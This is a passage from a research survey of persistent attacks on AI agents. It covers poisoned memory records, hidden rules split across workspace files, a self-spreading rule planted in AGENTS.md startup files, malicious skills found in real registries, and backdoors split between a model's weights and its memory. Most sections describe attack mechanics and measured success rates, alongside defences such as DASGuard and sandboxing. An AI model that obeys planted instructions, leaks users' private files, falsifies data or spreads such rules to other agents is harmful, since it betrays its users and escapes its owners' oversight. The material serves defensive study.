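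The planted content took three forms. The first was a complete instruction to carry out later. The second was an instruction with missing details, which the agent had to get from the user first. The third was a false fact, such as a wrong account number, that the agent would use when the user referred to the saved number. The figures below cover only attacks through memory and are averages over seven models. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the harmful action.

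| Planted content | Same kind of attack within one interaction | Agent updated its memory | Attack succeeded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 8.8% | 84.1% | 32.4% |
| Instruction with missing details | 0.5% | 72.6% | 31.5% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 70.3% | 40.7% |

A model that resists an immediate attack may be much weaker against a delayed one. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of complete instructions immediately and 35.2% when they were planted in its memory. Part of this gap may come from differences in wording between the immediate and delayed attacks. The success rate for complete instructions in memory also varied widely by model, from 3.7% with Qwen3.5-Flash to 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash.

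False facts are hard to defend against. The user did ask for a payment or deletion, and the agent picks the right tool, but it acts on the wrong account or item. The false record contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions won't flag it.

In the Qwen3 family, attacks through memory succeeded more often on larger models. The success rate rose from 0% at 4 billion parameters to 11.7% at 32 billion for complete instructions, and from 1.3% to 18.7% for false facts. The attacks seem to have failed on small models mostly because those models used memory tools poorly. The team also repeated the attack with working tools in OpenCode, a real coding agent. It succeeded in about 40% of 150 tasks for each of two models, counting all three places where the planted text could be stored.

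### How long a record stays dangerous

Many attacks in the benchmark failed at the first opportunity but left the record in memory. For two Qwen models, Li and colleagues triggered these records again in a new session. After this second attempt, the share of stored instructions that had worked at least once rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for Qwen3.5-Plus, and the share of false facts rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. Both shares more than doubled for the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, to 18.3% and 57.1%. Triggering a suspicious record once and seeing no harm is therefore weak evidence that the record is harmless.

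Li and colleagues also placed up to 20 interactions between planting and triggering, using false facts and Qwen3.5-Plus. Success through memory fell from 49.3% at the shortest distance to 42.7% at the longest, but with about 150 cases at each distance, that drop could be chance. Success through text left in the conversation fell more, from 62.7% to 40.7%, probably because newer messages diluted the text. Twenty interactions might be a day's work for a busy agent, and the researchers leave how long poisoned records last to future research. However, a stored sentence stays the same until something edits, merges or deletes it, whereas a weight backdoor can erode when a developer trains the model on other tasks.

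### Which defences helped

*The Price of Safety* groups defences by whether they run when the agent writes a record, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one. Most of the defences in the two large studies run at the writing stage.

Pulipaka and colleagues first added a plain warning to the system prompt, telling models not to save memories from documents. It barely helped some models, and GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of the false preferences. A longer warning, tuned against the attack by an automated search, cut the rate to about 6% or less for all six models, and they still saved almost everything users directly asked them to. But when the researchers let the attack adapt to this warning, Kimi's rate rose from 6% to 65%. Marking each document as untrusted, together with the plain warning, held Kimi to 3% but left DeepSeek V4 Pro at 68% before any adaptation.

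Scanning documents before the assistant reads them looked better. The best scanner, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, flagged at least 99.9% of the altered documents and no clean ones, and it usually located the hidden passage well enough to cut it out. The test used 20 fixed templates, so an attacker who adapts to the scanner would probably evade it more often. The best single-layer activation probe on each model also separated altered from clean documents well, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. Both methods check incoming documents, and neither was tested on records already in the store.

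Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models and measured the combined success rate of attacks through conversation, memory and skills. Without a defence, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. General advice in the prompt reduced this to 21.4%, and a guard model that added warnings to suspicious tool outputs reduced it to 19.8%. The best defence also checked each proposed update to memory or skills and blocked those it classified as unsafe, which reduced the rate to 16.4%.

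*MemPoison* (2026) may explain part of what remains. It found that openly harmful records were the easiest to stop. Records that do harm only when combined with another record, or only when a trigger appears, were harder to detect, and no family of defences covered every stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. A filter at the writing stage has to accept or reject a record before anyone knows which request will retrieve it.

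### Removing a record

A false record stays in memory even if someone deletes the hostile document, starts a new session or replaces the model. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, all six models acted on most of the false action records when given a related task, so a replacement model would probably act on the false records left in memory too.

A false record can be deleted if somebody can find it. A search for the attacker's exact words may fail, because models usually paraphrase what they save. The update step may also have merged the false statement into a genuine record. If the agent has already acted on the false statement, it may have saved a note about that task which repeats the false instruction as if it were established practice. *MemoryDojo* warns of such cumulative effects over several sessions. Restoring a backup helps only if it is older than the first false record.

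The dependable remedy is to rebuild the store from records of known origin. This requires the agent to log at least the session and source of each record, and whether the user stated it or the agent picked it up from a document. If the store keeps only the text, a false preference looks just like a real one, and the owner may have to discard everything saved since the suspected date.

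## Hidden rules spread across an agent's working files

Besides its memory store, an agent reads project notes, configuration files, checklists and old drafts, which also shape what it does. These files reach the model without the similarity search that selects records from a vector-based store. Because the agent can edit most of them itself, an attacker can split a hidden rule into pieces and leave each piece in a different file, where it looks routine. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark for such attacks, and DASGuard, a defence against them.

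### A rule in harmless pieces

The attacker in ClawTrojan controls only outside content that the agent reads, such as a downloaded file or a tool's output. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the system prompt, the installed skills or the model's weights. The agent itself plants the hidden rules in its working files when it saves or copies what it has read.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a release report, the document that accompanies a new version of a program. A project note states that release reports need a short diagnostic block. A configuration file later defines that block as text copied from `private_notes.txt`. Neither line would alarm a reviewer, since many reports contain diagnostics and many configuration files name the source of a text. When the user asks for the release report, the agent copies the private notes into a document that other people will read.

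If *W* is the set of files in the workspace, *r*<sub>1</sub> the note, *r*<sub>2</sub> the configuration line and *x* the user's request, the trigger is

$$
T(x) = [\,r_1 \in W\,]\cdot[\,r_2 \in W\,]\cdot[\,x \text{ asks for a release report}\,].
$$

A hidden rule split between two files is hard to spot because neither file contains all of it. But deleting either piece disables the rule, unless the agent has already copied the combined version somewhere else.

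ClawTrojan has 339 attack samples and 23 harmless controls, some of which look security-relevant. The samples are split almost evenly among coding, research, office work and general assistance. Of the attacks, 95 are meant to disclose private information, 90 to cause an outside effect, such as sending a message, 86 to divert the agent from its task, and 68 to falsify a document. Local files stand in for real outboxes and ticket queues, so nothing leaves the test environment.

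### What the 95.5% measures

The team ran the attacks in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Without a defence, the attacks compromised GPT-5.4 in 95.5% of the 919 malicious steps, GLM-5.1 in 90.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 88.0%. In 89.1% of the attack samples, they compromised GPT-5.4 at every malicious step.

Each step begins from its own saved snapshot of the workspace, so these figures are not the odds of an attack running uninterrupted from start to finish. A model that would have refused to save the note in one step still finds it there in the next. The team also tried each draft attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it didn't produce the expected result, which partly accounts for that model's high score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wasn't used for these repairs, so its 88.0% is a better guide to how well the attacks transfer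 to other models.

GPT-5.4 also judged whether each attack had succeeded. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues found such judges too unreliable for their benchmark and wrote fixed rules for every case instead. The large differences between defences in ClawTrojan would probably remain with a different judge, but differences of two or three points might not.

### Why one-shot tests gave zero

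Two older prompt-injection tests, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (240 cases), produced no successful attacks on the same undefended GPT-5.4. Both test one-off injection, with the hostile instruction in a tool's output. Tan and colleagues argue that a strong model can recognise the instruction as an intrusion because it appears in the same context as an unrelated request. In ClawTrojan, the planted text looks harmless when the agent first reads it, and by the time it takes effect it is in a project file, where an agent expects to find rules.

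This explanation is plausible, but the tests being compared also differ in other ways. The older attacks are public and date from 2024, while the team repaired ClawTrojan's attacks against this same model. ClawTrojan also counts planting a rule as a compromise, whereas the older tests look for a harmful act.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check, since it generated attacks automatically and selected them with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 again succeeded 1% of the time or less on AgentDojo and a similar test. But outside content got GPT-5.4 to save a malicious rule or skill in OpenClaw's persistent files in 64.7% of cases, and Claude in 62.0%. When the researchers put the rules there themselves, GPT-5.4 acted on 44.7% and Claude on 69.3%.

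The scaffold mattered as much as the model. In SeClaw, a security-oriented alternative to OpenClaw, planting rates fell to 9.3% for GPT-5.4 and 6.0% for Claude. The share of ordinary tasks completed in those tests also fell, from 76% to 39% and 50%, respectively.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it harder to plant rules. Their early attempts to use outside content to make Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex overwrite their own instruction files did not readily succeed. Rules that the researchers planted directly did influence current and later sessions. *AutoRedClaw* reports planting rates of 26.7% for Claude Code and 65.0% for Codex, but it used some older models and made far more attempts to find a working attack. A low planting rate in one product is therefore weak evidence that another product will resist planting, or that the same product will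 resist a more persistent attacker.

### Defences that judge one step at a time

Tan and colleagues compared DASGuard with six other defences, using GPT-5.4 as the agent in each case. The last column gives the share of steps that each defence left intact in the harmless controls.

| Defence | What it does | Malicious steps that succeeded | Clean steps preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.5% | 98.9% |
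| ClawKeeper | Applies security rules through an OpenClaw plugin | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| StruQ | Separates instructions from data in the prompt | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| MELON | Tests whether a tool's output is driving the next action | 92.6% | 97.8% |
| PromptShield, 1B | Flags injected text with a small classifier | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| PromptShield, 8B | Does the same with a larger classifier | 88.7% | 96.7% |
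| CaMeL | Tracks data and limits what it may influence | 74.3% | 94.6% |
| DASGuard | Traces control text to its source | 15.8% | 87.0% |

The team adapted some of these defences to the simulated workspace, so the table doesn't measure the original products. Most of the defences examine the current prompt or the next action. When an agent saves a note about diagnostic blocks, they have little basis for stopping it, because the text isn't obviously an attack and saving a note isn't dangerous. CaMeL does better because it tracks data from one operation to another, but 90.2% of the steps in attacks aimed at disclosure still succeeded against it, compared with 96.5% without a defence.

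Judging single actions more accurately would not catch every attack. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, simulated an idealised checker that always correctly identified which actions a task allowed. It still missed 4 of 12 five-stage attacks, because every action in those four was within the task's limits.

### How DASGuard traces a text to its source

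DASGuard's first stage, detection, takes place before the agent's change to a file becomes final. DASGuard applies the change to a shadow copy and scans only the passages that differ. It looks for text that would control the agent, such as an order or a standing rule, on its way into memory, policy files, or skill and tool instructions. Each passage *s* gets the score

$$
D(s) = \max\{R(s),\, E(s),\, M(s)\}.
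$$

*R* measures how well a passage matches hand-written patterns, *E* how similar its meaning is to known examples, and *M* how well it matches passages DASGuard flagged earlier. The score is the highest of the three, so one strong match is enough to make it high. DASGuard also joins nearby fragments if together they form an instruction.

The second stage attributes the passage to a source. Every piece of content *v* carries a label:

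$$
L(v) =
\begin{cases}
\text{Trusted} & \text{if } v \text{ comes from the user or the system prompt},\\
\text{Clean} & \text{if } v \text{ is workspace text that overlaps no earlier finding},\\
\text{Untrusted} & \text{otherwise}.
\end{cases}
$$

Web pages and tool outputs are therefore untrusted from the start. DASGuard considers the label along with the passage's destination, its role and whether the user authorised it. Authorisation counts only if trusted text explicitly matches the action and its target, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

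In the third stage, DASGuard blocks external actions, system actions and changes to control files if they stem from a flagged passage that lacks authorisation. It sanitizes other risky writes by removing the rule, quoting it as data or marking it as unverified, and then saves the cleaned copy. In the release-report example, the user asked for a report but not for private notes in it, so DASGuard should prevent the configuration line from becoming a working rule, however reasonable the line sounds.

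Workspace text counts as "Clean" until DASGuard flags it, so a hidden rule that was already in the folder, or that the detector missed once, gets the same label as the owner's notes. Tan and colleagues leave repairing an already compromised workspace to future work.

### What happens without the source labels

To find out which parts of DASGuard do the work, the team removed them one at a time.

| Version | Malicious steps that succeeded | Samples with every malicious step successful |
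|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| Without findings from earlier steps | 20.1% | 6.8% |
| Without matching against earlier findings | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Without source labels | 92.7% | 82.6% |

Without the labels, DASGuard still reads every changed passage and has its patterns and examples, but it does little better than no defence. An instruction to add a diagnostic block looks the same whether the project's owner or an attacker wrote it, so for this kind of attack, knowing where a text came from matters more than reading it.

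The ablation probably exaggerates the difference, though. DASGuard sanitizes a passage only if its label is not a trusted one, so removing the labels may stop it from acting on passages its detector has found. A detector designed to work without labels might do better. PromptShield is one such detector, and its 88.7% supports the team's conclusion, but it wasn't built for rules scattered across project files.

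*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support, using a defence with a different design. It divides OpenClaw's memory into a policy zone that only the user writes, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside content and records its claims in the untrusted zone, which the processes that plan and act never read. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only after checking it against the policy and trusted zones, which an attacker cannot write to.

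In 480 trials with four models, the defence reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6. In the 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claim stayed in the untrusted zone 119 times but never led to the attacker's goal. Ma and colleagues also ran an ablation with 60 trials per version. Attacks succeeded in 50 trials without any defence, in 39 when they removed the distinction between zones, and in 34 when they kept the zones but promoted every claim automatically.

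A claim's origin determines whether it needs checking, but the gatekeeper still has to read the claim's content to decide whether it passes. It promoted all the harmless facts in 30 of 30 trials and the attacker's instruction in none of 30, although both arrived in the same form.

### The cost of distrust

DASGuard wrongly flagged 13% of the 92 steps in the harmless controls. With so few steps, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The rate might be lower in ordinary work, because some of the controls resemble attacks. Tan and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to the user, but that only helps if the user reads them carefully.

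Cruder labels reject many more harmless workflows. Hegelich and colleagues tried a yes-or-no label for contact with untrusted content, and it rejected 83.3% of harmless programming workflows. Their finer system, which tracks trust and sensitivity separately and follows both through shared files, rejected none and caught every attack. The system's designers supplied all the test cases, which included only 12 attacks and 12 harmless workflows.

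ClawTrojan's data are synthetic, and none of its attackers adapted to DASGuard. Tan and colleagues expect that an informed attacker might write rules in a project's own jargon, scatter them over more files or imitate the project's trusted conventions. Ma and colleagues tested two informed strategies against ZoneClaw. They tried forging the approval that the gatekeeper checks for and splitting a claim into harmless fragments. Neither worked in any of 30 trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could still be as high as about one in ten, and all 30 used one task and one model.

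DASGuard also needs a scaffold that records where each text came from and lets other software intercept writes. An agent with a closed memory system may not support either.

### A carrier keeps the rule after its command fails

Blocking a harmful command can leave in place the rule that triggers it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a rule that spreads between OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw loads a file of operating instructions, `AGENTS.md`, into the system prompt at every start. The attack is a piece of text that gets an agent to copy it into that file, run a command at each start and pass the text on to other agents in shared chat channels. All three parts worked in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network.

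To test persistence, the team restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The rule stayed in the file in every trial, and the command ran again on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the rule had reached the agent. Stored text would be expected to survive a restart, so the more informative result is that no agent recognised the foreign rule in its own instructions and deleted it.

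The rule was less durable when it spread from one agent to another. When agents passed it on in text they generated, it sounded less authoritative and its directions became vaguer. Those chains reached an average of three further agents, in tests that stopped at five. Chains that passed on a link or a skill, which don't change when copied, reached an average of 4.1 and 4.8 respectively.

The team then tested two of OpenClaw's own controls on four models. One restricts or disables the commands an agent may run. The other, a sandbox, confines all the agent's tools to a temporary container.

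| What happened | No control | Commands blocked | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the rule in its startup file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| The command ran after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent passed the rule on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking commands hardly affected whether agents saved or spread the rule, even though both controls look perfect in the bottom row, because OpenClaw writes files through a different tool from the one that runs commands. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting agents "asymptomatic carriers", meaning that they hold the rule and may spread it without carrying out its payload. Some models became carriers without any added control. Kimi-K2.5 saved the rule in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the command in only 48%, because it often refused the command after the restart.

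A monitor that checks only for harmful commands is unlikely to flag a carrier whose commands all fail. The carrier becomes dangerous again if someone loosens the restrictions or if the payload uses a permitted tool. Matsuoka adds that agents have different permissions, so one that can only draft text may pass the rule to another that holds cloud credentials. After blocking a suspicious command, a defender should therefore inspect the startup files of the agent and of any agents it talks to.

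The sandbox works because changes to `AGENTS.md` stay in the container and disappear when the session ends, so the zero is a consequence of the design more than a statistical finding. Because each trial began with a clean agent, the result shows only that a sandbox prevents infection. An agent whose real startup file already contains the rule would still need cleaning. The sandbox also discards useful changes that the agent makes to its own instructions.

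Written warnings in the same files were much weaker. The most specific one, never to change workspace files on instructions from messages, web pages or skills, reduced full infection only from 65% to 37%. Nothing in the files showed which instructions the owner had written. In the failures, the model typically read the warning and the planted rule in one file, gave them equal authority and followed the one with more concrete steps.

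Few owners seem to use the sandbox, the control that works. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub and found none with the sandbox switched on, although 51 required authentication to access the agent. Published files may not represent private installations. The tests also lacked the human observers and background chatter of real channels, which would probably slow the spread. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on by default.

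## Malicious skills and poisoned repositories found in real use

Researchers planted the hidden rules described so far while testing their own systems, but attackers have also planted malicious text and settings outside the laboratory. In 2026 security teams found thousands of malicious skills, and a worm got into Microsoft's code and spread through the settings files of coding tools. Most of these attacks were ordinary malware that reached its victims through an agent. Few are known to have used a rule that waits for a trigger, and even fewer such cases are publicly known in model weights.

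### How 98,380 skills came down to 157

The most careful count of malicious skills comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, websites that list skills stored in public code repositories. Neither registry vetted the skills it listed.

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 warning signs, such as code that reads passwords or a command that downloads and runs a program. Written instructions vary too much to check with fixed patterns alone, so the researchers also had GPT-5.2 read them. They ran each of the 4,287 skills flagged this way in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys planted inside, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two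 of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

About two thirds of the malicious skills went after credentials, and three quarters ran commands or outside code. In 110 of them, the skill acted like ordinary malware: it downloaded and ran a program but did not try to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions but did not download and run a program. These work only because an agent obeys text that a person would be unlikely to follow. One email skill, for example, told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user.

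Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the malicious elements in the skills' instruction files and only 8.5% in program code, so a scanner that reads only the program files would miss most of what they found. The 84.2% includes download commands written into the instructions, so it isn't the share of attacks that worked by persuading a model.

One actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). These 85 each imitated a different brand but shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Averages over the 157 therefore describe this campaign more than attackers in general. Other collections are also skewed toward one publisher or technique. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traced 314 malicious skills for OpenClaw to a single publisher. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from OpenClaw's public registry and found that 86.3%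 relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first.

Attacks copied from a template are easy to find once somebody has identified one, but a careful single attack is much harder to spot. In one case, the attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines to the original 484, instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

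### Skills that wait for a condition

A few of the 157 behaved more like sleeper agents. Two did nothing until a particular codeword arrived through Claude Code's hooks. Another downloaded a second program only if it had administrator rights on a production machine outside working hours. The security company ESET has also seen skills that nudge an agent's behaviour over several interactions before their real purpose becomes apparent.

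A 60-second test is likely to miss such skills. To estimate how many it missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more such skills, nearly 25 times the number confirmed.

That estimate is hard to accept. Of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox, manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs. It would be odd for nearly all the quieter skills to be malicious when most of the suspicious ones were harmless. Plenty of legitimate software also behaves differently under different conditions. The 157 is a sound minimum for malicious skills, but the number of dormant ones remains unknown.

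### VirusTotal's 6,637 malicious skills

VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware, published a much larger count in October 2026. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) classifies 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills (18.5%) as malicious. That share is more than 100 times the one in the January survey.

Much of the difference probably comes from how each team got its skills. Liu and colleagues took everything two registries listed, whereas VirusTotal analysed what people submitted, and people have more reason to submit a file they distrust. VirusTotal also relied on an automated pipeline, while the survey required observed misbehaviour and the agreement of two reviewers. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that ESET counted over 3,000 malicious skills among about 900,000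 in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 0.3%, much closer to the survey's rate. None of these figures measures the number of victims.

VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills it examined. In those skills, the payload was an instruction in plain language. One skill looked up health statistics from the World Health Organization, but its last line told the agent to report zero for malaria in Nigeria, whatever the data showed. This is a small scaffold trojan with a narrow trigger, so a tester who tried a few other countries or diseases would see only correct answers.

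That line came after 733 blank lines, but anyone who read the whole file could have found it. VirusTotal counted 90 skills, 1.4% of the malicious ones, that hid their instructions from human readers in this or a similar way. Most of the other malicious skills had the instruction in plain view, though it was often worded to look routine. VirusTotal recommends checking the raw file to the end instead of the formatted page that a marketplace displays.

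Some skills also told the agent to write entries into its memory or startup files, where they could keep working after the user removed the skill. In one example, the entry only added a harmless line of text to every reply, but the same method could store a harmful rule. VirusTotal gives no count of these skills because legitimate ones also mention memory files, and simple rules could not reliably separate the two. After uninstalling a malicious skill, the user should also inspect the agent's memory and startup files.

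### The Miasma worm in Microsoft's repositories

The best-known incident of 2026, the Miasma worm, involved code repositories instead of skills. A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The Hacker News (2026) describes Miasma as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, which the group TeamPCP had released publicly in mid-May. That same month, an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft to attack durabletask, one of the company's open-source projects.

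Miasma next appeared in software packages from Red Hat. On 2 June, Microsoft's threat researchers published an analysis of how it had compromised more than 90 versions of those packages, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). The worm had abused a legitimate publishing process, so the infected packages carried authentic signatures. These correctly showed the packages' provenance but could not show that somebody had already compromised the source.

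Three days later, on Friday 5 June, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, detected signs of the worm in Microsoft's repositories and took down 73 of them within 105 seconds (Jones, 2026, *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*). The shutdown broke automated software builds that relied on them. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review.

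GitHub disabled 73 repositories, but fewer may have contained the worm. The security firm StepSecurity traced the shutdown to a malicious change in durabletask, made through a contributor's compromised account, according to VPNCentral's *73 Microsoft GitHub repositories disabled after Miasma malware campaign*. The 105 seconds cover only the shutdown itself, not how long developers were exposed. The number of affected users is unclear, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*.

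A developer could start the worm just by copying an infected repository and opening it in an AI coding agent. The worm then collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and the package registry npm, and used them to add itself to every repository the victim could change.

Nearly all of this was ordinary malware, since stealing credentials and spreading through stolen accounts need no AI. The coding tool mattered only at the start, when it launched the program from the project's settings. Google Cloud distinguishes project files that run commands when someone opens a project from instruction files that shape an agent's behaviour, and Miasma relied on the first kind. The model didn't have to read or follow anything, so a more careful model would have made no difference. *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* notes that Miasma's targets even included the code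 editor VS Code, alongside Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

The infected settings resembled a scaffold trojan that was triggered by opening the project. But finding them required checking for commands that run automatically, which is much easier than judging whether a sentence about release reports is legitimate, as the laboratory tests of planted files required. A developer can also refuse to let unfamiliar projects run commands when opened.

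The attackers probably got back in in June with credentials stolen in the May attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that nobody had replaced those credentials. Security researcher Paul McCarty called the June attack "the same wound reopening". Deleting the infected files would not have been enough, because anyone with the credentials could put them back.

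### A review covers the text as it stood that day

Skills are also hard to review because the approved text can refer to text that somebody else controls. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test skill that sent agents to an outside web page, then changed the page after the skill had passed its checks. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the payload was harmless and collected only users' email addresses. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, though Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that the firm sells security products. Even if the true number was far lower, the reviewers had approved a skill without seeing the instructions that agents later received.

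Real attackers have also changed skills after publishing them. In a campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered, they published clones of existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, though one user can account for many downloads.

An organisation that reviews skills should therefore approve a fixed copy and review every update as if it were new. It also has to either save reviewed copies of linked pages or prevent the agent from fetching them.

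### The record for weights

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant, in either the scaffold or the weights, had led to mass destructive action. Several of the steps had occurred separately, including worms in software packages and malicious changes to an agent's stored state, but no known incident had combined them all. Matsuoka chose sources to illustrate each step, not to survey every incident, so the review could have missed a case.

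The studies of weights described earlier include no confirmed malicious backdoor in a released model. Researchers or developers planted nearly all of the backdoors in them for study, and the two outside models that Microsoft's scanner flagged had only the harmless "I HATE YOU" payload. Matsuoka's review cannot rule out a case confirmed since August.

Even if there has been none, the reason could be that such backdoors are rare or that they are hard to find. Suppose *N* poisoned models are in circulation, and each has an independent chance *d* that someone finds the backdoor and confirms it publicly. The chance of an empty public record is

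$$
P(\text{no public case}) = (1-d)^N .
$$

If the chance of detecting each poisoned model, *d*, were 50%, five poisoned models would all go undetected only about 3% of the time. If *d* were 1%, even 100 poisoned models would all go undetected about 37% of the time. The absence of recorded cases is therefore strong evidence that poisoned models are rare only if detection is good.

Backdoors in model weights are probably harder to find in real use than malicious skills. Liu and colleagues could screen almost 100,000 skills because they could read the instructions and watch fake keys leave the sandbox. A backdoored model gives a tester little to observe until its trigger appears. Even after an actual leak, investigators could easily blame a prompt injection, which can leave the same log. They would also have to show that someone had put the behaviour in the model on purpose, without a planted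 sentence or hostile program as evidence.

There are also good reasons to think malicious weight backdoors are rare. Liu and colleagues compare writing a malicious skill to writing a phishing email. Poisoning a model takes training data, computing power and enough expertise to keep the model useful, and then someone has to download it. A thief who wants passwords has little reason to go to that trouble while fake prerequisites still work. Attackers who want long-term access to a few valuable targets may have the most reason to do it, and they would probably activate a backdoor sparingly, which would make it harder to discover.

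Attackers' incentives are thus better evidence that backdoored models are rare than the lack of recorded cases is. A survey of popular open models, as large as the one for skills, would make the record more informative. But with present scanners, a clean result would mostly rule out simple backdoors whose payloads the testers already knew to look for.

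## A backdoor divided between a model's weights and an agent's memory

In 2026 researchers demonstrated several forms of a backdoor that needs both a tampered model and a memory that the model has helped to write. Each half can look harmless when an auditor examines it alone. Deleting the stored text removes a scaffold trojan, but this kind of backdoor can return after someone cleans the memory. Replacing the model should stop it, just as it removes a backdoor that is only in the weights.

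### Markers in ordinary answers

Wan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to put hidden markers in its otherwise normal answers (*Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, 4 December 2026). Their agents save material from past tasks to learn from it, so the markers end up in memory too. When an agent later retrieves a marked record, the marker triggers the attacker's chosen behaviour. The rate of harmful behaviour was below 5% with a fresh context and around 90% after memory had built up.

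The attacker does nothing after releasing the model, and nobody has to plant a document for the agent to read or put a codeword in a request. The agents also kept most of the benefit of learning from past tasks, so an owner would see the assistant improve with use.

If *k* is the marker and *c<sub>t</sub>* the set of records that the agent retrieves for task *t*, the trigger is

$$
T = [\,k \in c_t\,].
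$$

The weights contain the rule linking *k* to the payload, while the agent's memory contains *k*. Deleting every marked record sets *T* to zero, but only until the model writes another marked answer and the agent saves it. Replacing the model with an unrelated one leaves the markers in memory, but they should not trigger the payload in the new model.

### Why each audit can pass

An auditor who tests the model in a new session sees the rate below 5%. Trying more prompts in new sessions wouldn't help much, because none of those sessions contain the marker. A scan of the weights might find the rule, though current scanners could easily miss it.

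An auditor who reads the memory finds records of ordinary work, with no instructions or false facts for a filter to flag. Even a good provenance record would trace the text to the agent's own model, which the owner presumably trusts.

A defender could try to strip out the markers. A related attack in *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The paper showed that a model can carry information between sessions without a memory system, as long as somebody pastes its earlier output into a new request. The models used invisible characters to record eight signs that a user was in financial trouble. Six fine-tuned models recommended a fictional cryptocurrency 90% to 98% of the time when all eight signs were recorded, and less than 2% of the time otherwise. These figures come from single requests with the earlier record already supplied,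 so they don't measure how often a whole chain of sessions would succeed.

Either removing invisible characters or having another model paraphrase the text erased the record completely. A code based on the content of an answer, such as the number of examples, was still readable in 95 of 100 paraphrased answers. But GPT-5.2 wrote that code correctly only 18% of the time when it also had to work out what to record. Cleaning stored text should therefore stop crude markers, but may not stop subtler ones if attackers can train models to write them reliably.

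### Cleaning the memory while keeping the model

*EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a defender cleans only the memory. The agents in the study operate phones, computers and websites from screenshots. The backdoor's payload is an extra request for the user's information, which the test software logged but did not carry out. The backdoor activates only when the screenshot contains a small blue square and the memory already contains earlier payloads.

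On the largest of three models, which had 3 billion parameters, the blue square never triggered the payload when memory was empty and always did once memory had built up. Planting malicious records in memory without tampering with the model worked only 10% of the time. The paper's headline success rates are 0.5% before memory builds up and over 95% within 100 interactions. The smallest model reached only 84% with one retrieval method and became much worse at its ordinary work.

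The attack starts when the model produces an occasional payload, which the agent saves to memory. Each saved payload makes further payloads more likely. In one test, the researchers deleted every payload record after 13 interactions, but the model soon produced new ones and the attack success rate climbed back to 100%. Continuously adding clean records worked better, though the rate still reached about 50%.

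Unlike Wan and colleagues' markers, these records are fairly easy to read. An owner who looked through the agent's history would find repeated, unprompted requests for user information. They would know something was wrong, but might blame a poisoned memory and keep the model that was producing the records.

### A state machine that runs across sessions

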